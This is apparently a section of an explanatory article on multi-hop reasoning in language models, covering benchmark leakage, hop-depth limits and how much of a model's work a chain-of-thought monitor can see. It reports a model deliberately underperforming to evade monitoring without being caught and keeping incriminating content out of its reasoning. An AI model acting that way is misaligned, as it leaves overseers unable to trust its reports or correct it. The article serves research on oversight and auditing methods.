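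The cost of an error also affects which answers overseers should review first. A one-hop answer with a 5% chance of a $10,000 mistake has an expected loss of $500, so it should come before a three-hop answer with a 40% chance of a $1,000 mistake, which has an expected loss of $400.

### When a model does better than its parts suggest

A confident, correct answer can be suspicious too. Suppose a model gets the three hops of a question right 50%, 60% and 40% of the time when asked about each separately, but immediately gives the right answer to the whole question with 95% confidence. If the hops are independent, it should get the whole question right only about 12% of the time, so it may have taken a shortcut or seen the question in its training data.

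One such success is weak evidence of a leak. If 5% of the questions had leaked and the model gets 95% of leaked questions right, a correct answer raises the chance of a leak from 5% to only about 29%:

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 0.29

A pattern across many questions is much stronger evidence than one correct answer. If the model got 60 of 100 such questions right instead of the expected 12, it would probably have some other way to get the answer on more than half of them.

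Small changes to the question help show how the model reached its answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first entity is deleted, it is probably guessing. If it does badly on new questions of the same form about equally famous entities, the original questions may have leaked into its training data. If rewording the separate hops makes the model much better at them, bad phrasing explains its earlier failures.

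Leaks can also distort a whole benchmark. If most of the leaked questions are deep, the benchmark will make the model look better at deep questions than it is.

### How much can a reader of the reasoning see?

When a model knows the individual facts well, a correct immediate answer to a deep question may mean that it combined them without writing anything down. This matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought. A model that needs written reasoning to get through four hops has to write down some of the intermediate answers, where a reader can check them. If it can manage four hops without writing, it may still write out the steps, but it could leave one out or give a different route from the one that produced the answer.

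The number of hops a model can handle when it answers immediately is a rough guide to how much it can leave out of its written reasoning. By Subramani's estimate, the limit is two to three hops for GPT-5.6 Sol and four to five for GPT-6 Astra, so on a typical four-hop question, a reader would see less of the necessary work in Astra's reasoning. An overseer can test this by asking the same questions with and without written reasoning. If accuracy is the same, the written reasoning may not have produced the answer.

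In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure the same ability in human time, on many kinds of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon without a chain of thought is how long people typically take on tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately. Across 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, this horizon doubled about once a year, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans.

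Researchers who later gave most of the same tasks to GPT-6 Astra put its horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Ward and colleagues' trend would not have reached 25 minutes until 2030. But Astra's figure is much less certain, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to measure its limit. The researchers' first estimate was 2.5 hours, which fell to about 19 minutes when they added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. If Astra could do some two-hour tasks, its horizon would be longer than 19 minutes.

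Overseers also can't convert a time horizon in minutes into a number of hops. Someone who knows the facts could probably work through Subramani's six-hop question about Einstein's birth city in a couple of minutes, but Astra usually got it wrong. The horizon averages over very different abilities, so an overseer who cares about multi-hop questions should measure the depth limit on those questions.

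OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed without being caught. OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

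Splitting questions is one such method, because it compares answers and doesn't depend on what the model writes in between. It might even expose deliberate falsehoods, if Fluri and colleagues are right to assume that true answers are easier to keep consistent. But that assumption is weaker for a model that can work out what it would say in another conversation without writing it down.
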